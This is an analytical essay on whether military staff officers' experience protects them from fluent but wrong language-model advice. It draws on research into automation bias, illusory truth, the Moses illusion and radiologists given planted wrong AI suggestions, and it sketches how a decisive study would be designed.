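# Whether professional expertise protects officers from fluent but wrong AI advice

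## What protection against fluent but wrong advice would look like

A military staff is the group of officers who help a commander understand a situation, choose a plan and turn the plan into orders. Staffs have begun to do part of this work with language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These programs sometimes make fluent errors, which are false or unsound statements in clear, confident, professional-sounding text. An example is a march time that is forty minutes too short in a paragraph that otherwise looks like good staff work.

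The usual safeguard is an officer who reads the draft before it goes anywhere. A major with long practice as a planner may catch more errors than a lieutenant fresh from training, but this comparison combines several kinds of experience. Evidence that experienced people follow machines less does not settle the question, because people can follow less advice without being better at telling good advice from bad.

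### What a staff produces

The U.S. Army plans with a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. A staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several alternative plans (called courses of action), tests each against what the enemy might do, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the orders. The Army's 2023 handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* likens the method to a crew-served weapon, which takes time and training to master.

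Planning continues after the fighting starts. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, illustrates this with the American 9th Infantry Division in June 1944. In about ten days the division landed in Normandy, passed through another division's lines, crossed the Douve River, cut off the Cotentin peninsula and turned north to attack Cherbourg. Under current doctrine, some of its staff would have controlled the passage of lines while others finished the orders for the river crossing and a separate cell planned the attacks beyond the river.

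Alongside the plans, each staff section (intelligence, fires, logistics and so on) keeps a running estimate, which Army doctrine defines as "the continuous assessment of the current situation". *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024) says an estimate should hold facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. It criticizes staffs for briefing raw figures and leaving the commander to work out what follows from them. The staff should give the commander the conclusion, and must be able to show how they reached it when someone asks.

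That last demand is hard to meet for an officer whose nine came from a language model. At an Army workshop on AI-generated courses of action, one officer worried about recommending a plan to his commander without being able to explain why it was recommended. Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, who report his concern for the Modern War Institute at West Point, add that a model will give a reason if asked, but that the reason may also be made up.

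### Why wrong text reads as well as right text

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes by repeating that prediction. Further training makes it follow instructions, and a user can give it documents to work from, but it still writes the same way. Hawkins and colleagues say it does so without a notion of what is true.

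Fluency is no guide to accuracy. A model whose training text includes many operations orders will produce the right headings and verbs and a plausible name for a phase line (a line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement), whether or not the line exists. A tired captain who is unsure of a route may leave a gap or a vague phrase that alerts the reader, but polished text gives no such hint. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warn commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications.

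In another Modern War Institute article, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, describe seeing this happen during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operations order in correct doctrinal format. Over the planning cycle, the tools also got unit designations wrong, inverted phase lines, invented believable names for control measures that were not in the original order, and made errors of half an hour to an hour in time-distance calculations.

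The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors, and they credit training and discipline. They may be right, but an account like this can list only the errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many, if any, were missed. It also doesn't compare the chiefs with less experienced staff.

### How forces use the tools in late 2026

Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that on 31 August the US Defense Department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, where Google's Gemini was the first to go live. The portal is intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and all three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the official description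 of the military ChatGPT as supporting document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that this growth in users took six months, and that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or other assessment of the quality of the output.

Units differ in what they let language models do. Col. Ryan Bell, who commands the Fort Polk brigade, gave each staff section its own chatbot trained on doctrine. Bell said the brigade could use AI to issue a warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing, in under half an hour. But his staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, because he thinks language models do not really understand three-dimensional space, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*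 (2026).

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to wargame courses of action. Another experiment at the college, also in Small Wars Journal, tried the models on mission analysis and found them helpful for text-heavy tasks and for "filling expertise shortfalls", provided that humans validated the results. But a staff that turns to a model because nobody in the room knows bridging has nobody there to validate its advice on the subject.

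How any of this affects the officers' own thinking is, in the word of Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, "unexplored".

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

These tools are decision-support systems, software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even when evidence contradicts it. In a headquarters, this means officers rely on the machine's output instead of searching and checking for themselves.

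The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operations officer who publishes the order with the inverted phase lines still in it has made a commission error. The Fort Polk staff used a tool to pull tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order. If the tool had left out a deadline and nobody had checked the original, the staff would have made an omission error. Reading the tool's output carefully is a poor defence against omission errors, since nothing in the output is wrong.

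Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting machine advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. A staff that throws out a sound draft loses the hours it would have saved, and an officer who replaces a correct march time with a worse estimate introduces an error into the order.

### Four things that "experience" can mean

Subject expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the task itself, such as planning a river crossing. An engineer officer who has it may sense at once that a crossing time is too short.

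Doctrinal familiarity is knowledge of a force's official concepts, terms, planning steps and document formats. An officer can have this knowledge without practical experience. For example, an officer can know the layout of an operations order by heart without ever having moved a battalion across a river.

Tool experience is practice with a particular AI system, including having seen it fail. Many users of GenAI.mil were already familiar with chatbots from outside work, according to a Pentagon official cited by The Next Web. It is doubtful that this familiarity helps. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people with only a little familiarity with a technology became overconfident about what it could do.

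Rank, or years served, is the easiest kind of experience to record and probably the poorest guide to the other kinds. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes even a battalion's executive officer and operations officer as likely to be inexperienced in leading and teaching the planning process. Those two officers would be checking everyone else's drafts.

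Subject expertise could help an officer spot a time-distance calculation that is an hour out, but it would help much less with an invented control measure that has a plausible name. Checking the original order would expose the invented measure, whether the officer is an expert or a beginner.

### Three officers and a hundred pieces of advice

Suppose three officers each receive the same 100 items of advice from a language model, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Officer A accepts 90% of the right items and 70% of the wrong ones. B accepts 60% and 40%, and C accepts 90% and 30%.

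| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right items accepted (of 80) | 72 | 48 | 72 |
| Right items thrown away | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong items accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong items rejected | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Gap between acceptance rates | 20 points | 20 points | 60 points |

B is stricter than A but no better at discrimination, which means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap between those two acceptance rates, which is 20 points for both A and B. B accepts 56 items, 8 of them wrong, while A accepts 86, 14 of them wrong. B therefore catches 6 more errors than A but also rejects 24 more right items, four for every extra error caught. The resulting plan is hardly more accurate, since about 14% of what B accepts is wrong, compared with about 16% for A. C accepts 78 items, nearly as many as A, and fewer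 than 8% of them are wrong.

The gap is a slightly crude measure, because a 20-point difference near the top of the scale can mean more than the same difference in the middle. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of judgment, converts each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve before subtracting. On that measure A scores 0.76, B 0.51 and C 1.81, so the sceptic does somewhat worse than the trusting officer.

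A commander might still prefer B to A. If accepting a wrong item could lead to fratricide and rejecting a right one adds only ten minutes of rework, it is worth rejecting four right items to stop one wrong one. But this doesn't require expertise. An officer can avoid all wrong advice by rejecting everything, which has the same effect as switching the tool off.

A and B have a real counterpart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Others also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, with explanations. They followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The gap between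 how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice grew only slightly, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the system was usually right and people agreed with it more. This is the "blind-adherence paradox", in which a team can score better while its human member gets no better at spotting errors.

The same experiment produced a small result on expertise. When the AI was wrong, participants who knew more about cars overruled it more often. Their knowledge may have protected them, or they may simply have been more stubborn about taking advice. The only way to tell is to check whether they also overruled the AI more often when it was right.

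Confidence is one likely source of stubbornness. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask a generative model for advice. The more confident people were in their own planning, the less their final plans resembled what the model had offered. If officers gain confidence with rank faster than they gain skill at a given task, senior officers will follow AI advice less but be no better at telling good advice from bad.

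### What a decisive study would need

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when it is right and decline to when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Several reported how often participants agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but the review notes that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. A study that could settle whether expertise protects officers from wrong advice would need a different design, parts of which exist in an experiment with radiologists reading mammograms and another at West Point.

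A study testing for this protection would need real officers at several levels of experience, and it would have to measure subject expertise, knowledge of doctrine, practice with the tool and seniority separately. Simply comparing captains with colonels could reveal a difference without showing which of these had produced it.

The officers would read text from a language model, in the formats a staff uses, containing errors the researchers had planted so that they know what there is to find. The Fort Polk list is a fair starting point for these errors, and the researchers could also leave out a deadline or two to test whether officers notice omissions. The wrong passages would have to be as well written as the right ones, or the study would measure how well officers spot bad writing. The text would also need plenty of correct passages, because without them nobody could tell officer C from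 an officer who rejects everything.

The study would also need a group that does the same task without AI. Suppose majors reach the right answer 85% of the time unaided and 70% of the time after reading wrong advice, while the figures for lieutenants are 60% and 45%. The majors do better in both conditions, but the wrong advice lowers each group's accuracy by 15 points. In this example, expertise makes the majors better planners but doesn't make them harder to mislead.

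Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed instead get their baseline by asking each participant for an answer, then showing the advice and allowing a change of mind. Researchers can then count how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. The drawback for staff work is that an officer who opens a finished draft at hour four of a planning cycle may have formed no view of the problem, and having to form one first could itself be a protection. With a separate unaided group as the baseline, the officers who get the draft can read it as they would in a headquarters.

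## What laboratory psychology shows about knowledge, fluency and missed errors

An officer who opens a finished draft with no view of the problem may form one quickly. Skilled people often assess a situation within seconds and notice when part of it doesn't fit. If they can do that with staff work, experience should protect them even when the draft is well written.

### How experts recognize trouble

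In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting companies make decisions at fires. Most of the time the commanders considered only one option, not the two that the researchers had expected them to compare. They recognized the fire as a type they knew from a decade or more of work, and this brought an action to mind. They then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they saw a problem they adjusted the plan, and if they couldn't adjust it they went on to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that researchers have found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and control.

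A draft order could set off the same process. An engineer major reads that a battalion will take two hours to cross a river by raft, pictures the crossing, and sees that a company would still be waiting on the near bank when the time was up. At first she may not be able to say what bothered her. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked the nurses about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

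However, Klein's kind of research doesn't usually count errors. Researchers in his tradition tend to pick experts by asking colleagues who is good, and they reconstruct the decisions from interviews. They can therefore describe how a respected commander thinks without knowing how often he is wrong. A fire commander also sees the actual fire, while a staff officer checking a draft sees an account of a situation, which may leave out the detail that would have alerted him to a problem.

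### Two conditions for reliable intuition

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure, an effect he named the "illusion of validity".

Kahneman and Klein spent several years working out when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and they mostly agreed. They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is quick and hard to dispute. Feeling confident in a hunch doesn't show that it comes from skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe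 a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

James Shanteau's 1992 review divided professions along similar lines. It found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and photo interpreters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts were on different lists, though they may work in the same section of a headquarters. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An auditor who is reliable on accounts receivable may be much weaker at detecting fraud.

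The conditions are hard to apply because often the only way to learn whether an environment is regular is to see whether anyone gets good at it, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Kahneman and Klein concede that nobody could be sure whether the environment was regular when Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasting. His experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers.

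Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as an uncertain activity in which good moves still reliably improve the odds, so war meets the first condition. Peacetime staff planning meets the second less well. A planner may write dozens of orders in a career and see units carry out only a few of them, in exercises against soldiers playing the enemy. When an exercise plan fails, the fault may lie with the plan, the unit, the weather or the umpire, and the planner has probably moved on to the next plan before anyone works out which. Kahneman and Klein blame this kind of late, sparse and ambiguous feedback for overconfidence in the long-term judgments of finance professionals and intelligence analysts.

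Other parts of the job give officers clearer feedback. When a march planned for two hours takes three, the column arrives an hour late and everybody knows it. Officers who move fuel, ammunition and vehicles are corrected this way in barracks as well as in the field, but officers who predict how an enemy commander will respond to a feint hardly ever are. Staff expertise is therefore likely to be fractionated too, strong in movement and supply and much weaker in predicting the enemy, whatever the officer's rank.

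Exercises may even teach the wrong lesson. Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. If evaluators grade a staff partly on whether its products are on time and correctly formatted, officers may learn to treat a tidy order as a sign of a sound plan.

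For most of an officer's career, a clear, complete annex was a fairly good sign that the captain who wrote it had thought the problem through, because writing one took thought. That sign is unreliable when a language model writes the annex. An officer with twenty years of reading staff work has relied on it the most and may need longer to unlearn the habit than a lieutenant who never relied on it. This is a guess, though it follows from Kahneman and Klein's account of how intuition forms.

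### Why an easy read feels true

Processing fluency is the ease a person experiences when taking in information. The "fluent" in "fluent error" describes the text, but well-written text is likely to be easy to process. People treat this ease as evidence that the information is true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often.

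Most experiments raise fluency by repetition instead. Participants read a set of statements, usually rating how interesting each one is, and later judge whether statements in a longer list, which mixes the old ones with new ones, are true. They call more of the old statements true than the new ones, whether or not the statements are correct. This is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In an earlier meta-analysis, Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate size for psychology.

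Part of the effect is that people become less strict about what they accept as true. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate a general bias towards "true" from how fast people gather evidence. Repetition shortened reading times and produced the bias. It also sped up the gathering of evidence, but only when the analysis included reading time. A reader with this bias accepts more statements, both true and false, as officer A did in the three-officer example.

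Researchers long assumed that repetition makes a falsehood seem truer only to people who don't know the answer. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this with statements that many people could check against memory, for example that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. One measure of knowledge counted a falsehood as known if at least 60% of an earlier sample had answered correctly. For the other, each participant chose between the true and false versions of the statement. On both measures, repetition made falsehoods seem truer even to people who knew better, which the researchers called knowledge neglect. In a second experiment they fitted mathematical models to true-or-false answers, and concluded that people can answer "true" because a statement is easy to read, before they consult memory.

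Later research has supported their result more than their explanation. Experiments by Fazio's group found the effect in children and with statements that almost everyone knows to be true or false. But Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed that the existing data could not rule out the opposite account, in which people search memory first and rely on how easy a statement is to process only when the search fails. They ran two experiments to distinguish between the two accounts.

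In the first study, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. Repetition had an effect size of 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones. The memory-first model fitted these answers, but the ease-first model did not. In the second study, 126 students at the University of Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. A useful hint, such as that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not, made them much better at telling true from false, but it didn't shrink the effect of repetition. The memory-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, but neither fitted well.

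If people judge a statement by how easily it reads before they search their memory, an expert can know the right answer and never consult it, but if they search memory first, knowledge protects the expert whenever the search succeeds. Shechter and Klauer argue that the search is harder for false statements than for true ones. A true statement closely resembles the stored fact, which helps the reader recall it. A false one resembles it less, and the reader must also notice the mismatch. This is why a person can pass a test on a fact and still fail to use it when reading a sentence that contradicts it.

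The effect of repetition also depends on the reader's purpose. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had participants judge the accuracy of statements when they first saw them. This prevented repetition from making the statements seem truer later, but only if participants had relevant knowledge. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) also found no effect after accuracy-focused reading, whether advertising exposure was high or low. Telling people to check for accuracy may therefore help experts more than beginners, who have less knowledge to check against.

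These experiments used trivia, mostly with students or paid online participants, and almost all of them used repetition to make statements easier to process. None tested well-written professional prose, so it is an inference that good writing has the same effect. Repetition does happen in a headquarters, though. If a model puts a false load limit for a bridge into a running estimate, the same figure can turn up in the briefing slides and then the order, and by then it will look familiar.

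### Errors that specialists read past

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although they know that it was Noah. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this Moses illusion and found that participants fell for about half of such questions despite knowing the relevant facts. The wrong word has to be close to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses. Beucler (2025), in *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, explains the response as the product of two competing intuitions, one correct and one incorrect. The strength of the incorrect one depends on how closely the two words are related in meaning. The wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines at Fort Polk were similarly close to the correct versions.

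Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether specialists miss errors in their own field. They asked biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, some containing a false premise, and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners, the gold prospectors of 1849, were searching for oil. The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. Since each group served as the comparison for the other, general carefulness can't explain the difference.

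Even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the false words, the specialist students still missed some errors, so they had probably not just skipped over the words. According to an article on the website Brewminate, for example, biology graduate students will try to answer a question that begins with the claim that water contains two atoms of helium.

These students were warned that the material contained errors, but an officer reading a routine estimate gets no such warning. The students were also early in their careers. A historian with thirty years' practice might do better, or might only read faster. The students may also have been warier of everything in their own field, including sound questions.

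Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed Moses-type questions in an easy or a difficult font. Readers of the difficult font caught more of the distorted questions but gave fewer correct answers to the undistorted ones, so the font's effect looks at least partly like officer B's strictness. Hard-to-read print is also a doubtful remedy because a related claim, that it helps people solve trick arithmetic problems, was not supported when Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies in 2015.

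Readers' expectations also affect whether they catch errors. In *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010), participants caught more of the distortions when distortions were common. Better language models would then make each remaining error harder to catch, because readers would meet fewer errors. An experiment that plants errors in every third paragraph may also overstate how well the same officers would catch errors at work.

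### How expertise can add to the risk

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians. They coached him to fill the talk with invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators heard him in person, and another 44 professionals, including teachers and administrators, watched a recording. Most of the answers on their rating forms were favourable, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

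The study is better known than its design justifies. It had no comparison lecture with real content, and its audience was professional but not expert in game theory. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated it with the original film and published the results in 2014. Their students also rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly, they did not think they had learned anything from it.

Research on overclaiming comes closer to the problem of the invented control measure. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew a list of financial terms, some of them made up, such as "pre-rated stocks". According to a summary by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, people who considered themselves experts claimed to know both real and bogus terms, even after a warning. In another experiment, people who felt well informed after an easy geography quiz claimed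 to know more places that don't exist. But the participants were members of the public who rated their own expertise, and people with real expertise might behave differently.

*The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* reports evidence from people with real knowledge of a field. Participants studied a set of logos and later said which ones they had seen. Experts said "seen" more often for logos from their own field, whether or not the logos had been in the set, because they had trouble telling whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from earlier exposure. Their memory for these logos was no worse than for other logos. They did remember better when tested with new photographs from their field, which they could not have seen before the experiment. If a model invented a phase line and named it from the usual stock of names, the name would resemble the logos, because officers could know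 it from earlier exposure.

Expertise can also fade without the expert noticing. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics in general. They overrated themselves on topics close to their college major because they didn't realize how much detail they had forgotten. A college major is a modest form of expertise, and explaining a subject differs from catching an error in it. Still, a colonel who last calculated a river crossing as a captain may also not realize how much they have forgotten.

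In two 2008 papers, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied a different fault in chess players. They set up positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Experts who had found the familiar win said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first idea. The familiar solution cut experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, so the experiments support both sides of the argument over whether expertise protects against error. Unlike wrong AI advice, the familiar solution did work, though more slowly, and the players had thought of it themselves. It remains an open question whether a machine's plan would hold an expert's attention in the same way.

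Kahneman and Klein also describe anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered shifts their own estimate towards it. They expect people who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 to guess about $35,000 higher than people who first consider $30,000. Researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales, where some of the people making the estimates are professionals. People influenced by an anchor confidently deny it. A march time in an AI draft is an anchor for an officer who reads it before working one out.

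Mars (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently. On this account, shared vocabulary triggers experts' pattern recognition, which feels the same as it does in their own field, so they see no reason to check. Thinking harder doesn't help because they reason with the same mental models. Other people's deference sustains their confidence, and feedback comes too late to correct it. Novices have no strong hunch to follow, so they stay cautious.

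The mechanism is plausible, but Mars presents no new data and claims more than the cited evidence supports. Tetlock's forecasters did no better than newspaper readers at long range, but that doesn't mean they did worse. Mars also relies repeatedly on a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, which measured how well experts predict the time novices need for a task. People in some professions also seem to know their limits. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A staff includes logistics specialists, but also generalists whose job is to form a view on everyone's annex.

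### Where experts should and should not be safer

If these mechanisms carry over to staff work, an officer's advantage should vary from line to line within a draft. It should be largest for figures in tasks the officer has done often and whose results were easy to see. A transport officer should reject an impossible march time and accept the realistic one next to it, which matches officer C's pattern. The advantage should shrink as the error gets closer to the truth. A march time that is thirty minutes short is harder to notice than one that is three hours short, and anybody may miss a neighbouring battalion's number in place of the right one.

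Expertise is unlikely to help officers catch invented details, because nothing in memory contradicts a place or control measure that never existed. If the overclaiming results hold for real specialists, a senior officer may be more likely than a lieutenant to believe he remembers such a detail. Peacetime gives officers little feedback on their judgements of the enemy's likely behaviour, so experienced officers will probably hold firmer opinions about it without being much more accurate, which would make them more like officer B.

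Evidence is scarcest for the cases in which experts would be expected to do worse than beginners. Examples are a familiar plan that is workable but second best, and an annex from a neighbouring specialty that uses the same words for different things. For the familiar plan, the chess results suggest that the risk is highest at intermediate skill, because beginners don't recognize the standard solution and the very best players can still find a better one. A study that compared only lieutenants with the most skilled planners could therefore miss the officers most at risk.

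Experts should outperform beginners at catching errors most when both are checking for accuracy, because experts then have more knowledge to use. Their advantage should shrink when both are skimming for format late in a planning cycle, or when the last hundred drafts were sound. An experiment with rested officers who know the drafts contain planted errors would therefore test expertise under the most favourable conditions.

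## Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions

Several research teams have given radiologists wrong AI advice to see whether the experienced ones resist it. Radiology suits these tests because years of practice are easy to count, and a biopsy or later scan can often show whether the patient had the disease when the image was taken. Researchers can also choose which suggestions will be wrong.

### Twelve wrong categories

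Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next and in experiments like this runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). The researchers actually supplied the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

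AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience in each of the three groups. The last three rows of the table follow from the published accuracy figures.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
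| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Drop | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, at most | 80.2% | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| Gap between acceptance rates, at least | about 0 points | 6.1 points | 27.8 points |

Experience partly protected the veterans, whose accuracy fell about three-fifths as much as the beginners' did. They still gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The middle group had nearly twice the beginners' experience but did hardly any better than the beginners. Dratsch had expected wrong advice to sway the less experienced radiologists but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

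The veterans were closer to officer C, who tells good advice from bad, than to officer B, who is stricter about everything. When a suggestion was right, giving the correct category amounted to accepting it, so each group accepted about 80% of the right suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, a correct rating meant that the radiologist had rejected it, but an incorrect rating could mean that the radiologist had either accepted it or made some other mistake. The table therefore gives only an upper limit for wrong suggestions accepted. Even at that limit, the veterans accepted right suggestions far more often than wrong ones.

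However, nobody read these mammograms without AI suggestions, so the experienced radiologists may have been more accurate overall but just as easy to mislead. They would then resemble the imaginary majors, whose accuracy fell as much with wrong advice as the lieutenants' did. The groups were also small, averaging nine radiologists.

A wrong suggestion can be too high, which may lead to a needless biopsy, or too low, which may lead a doctor to miss a cancer. The difference in bias that Dratsch and colleagues report between experience levels applies to suggestions that were too high. On their measure of how much these raised radiologists' ratings, the least experienced radiologists averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2.

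### The same scans with and without AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in Munich that adds the missing comparison between working with and without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false alarm from the AI. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, much as an officer might read a finished draft before studying the problem.

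The AI marked aneurysms in some places where there were none. When the three least experienced radiologists, all in about their first year of training, read these places without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm. When they could see the AI's mark, this fell to 7 of 30. The three certified neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the mark. The three radiologists with experience between these groups went from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be chance.

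Beginners and specialists judged these false alarms equally well without the AI, so a difference in unaided skill doesn't explain why only the beginners changed their minds. This is the clearest evidence in radiology that experience can make a person harder to mislead, though it rests on three specialists. With the AI, the beginners found all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it, but they correctly cleared fewer scans.

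Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a 2026 experiment with even fewer people. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one, so that the errors were plausible. When the advice appeared before the radiologists had decided, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases (25 of 60 decisions) and the most experienced pair in 30.0% (18 of 60). One junior radiologist who was unusually trusting of the AI could account for that difference.

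The experiment also tested whether forming a view first protects against wrong advice. In half of the altered readings, the radiologists made their own judgment before they saw the advice. They then gave up a correct answer for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases, hardly less than the 36.1% in which they followed it when it came first. This is discouraging for an officer who hopes that working out his own march time first will protect him from a wrong one. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, nevertheless tells trainees to read the image before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection available.

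### When the machine marks nothing

The AI had marked a place on the scan, so the Munich radiologists all had something to check. Many assumed its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mammogram readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share they correctly identified, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

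Fourteen years of practice therefore did not prevent a large fall. The study didn't compare these readers with beginners, so it is unknown whether their experience made the fall smaller. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

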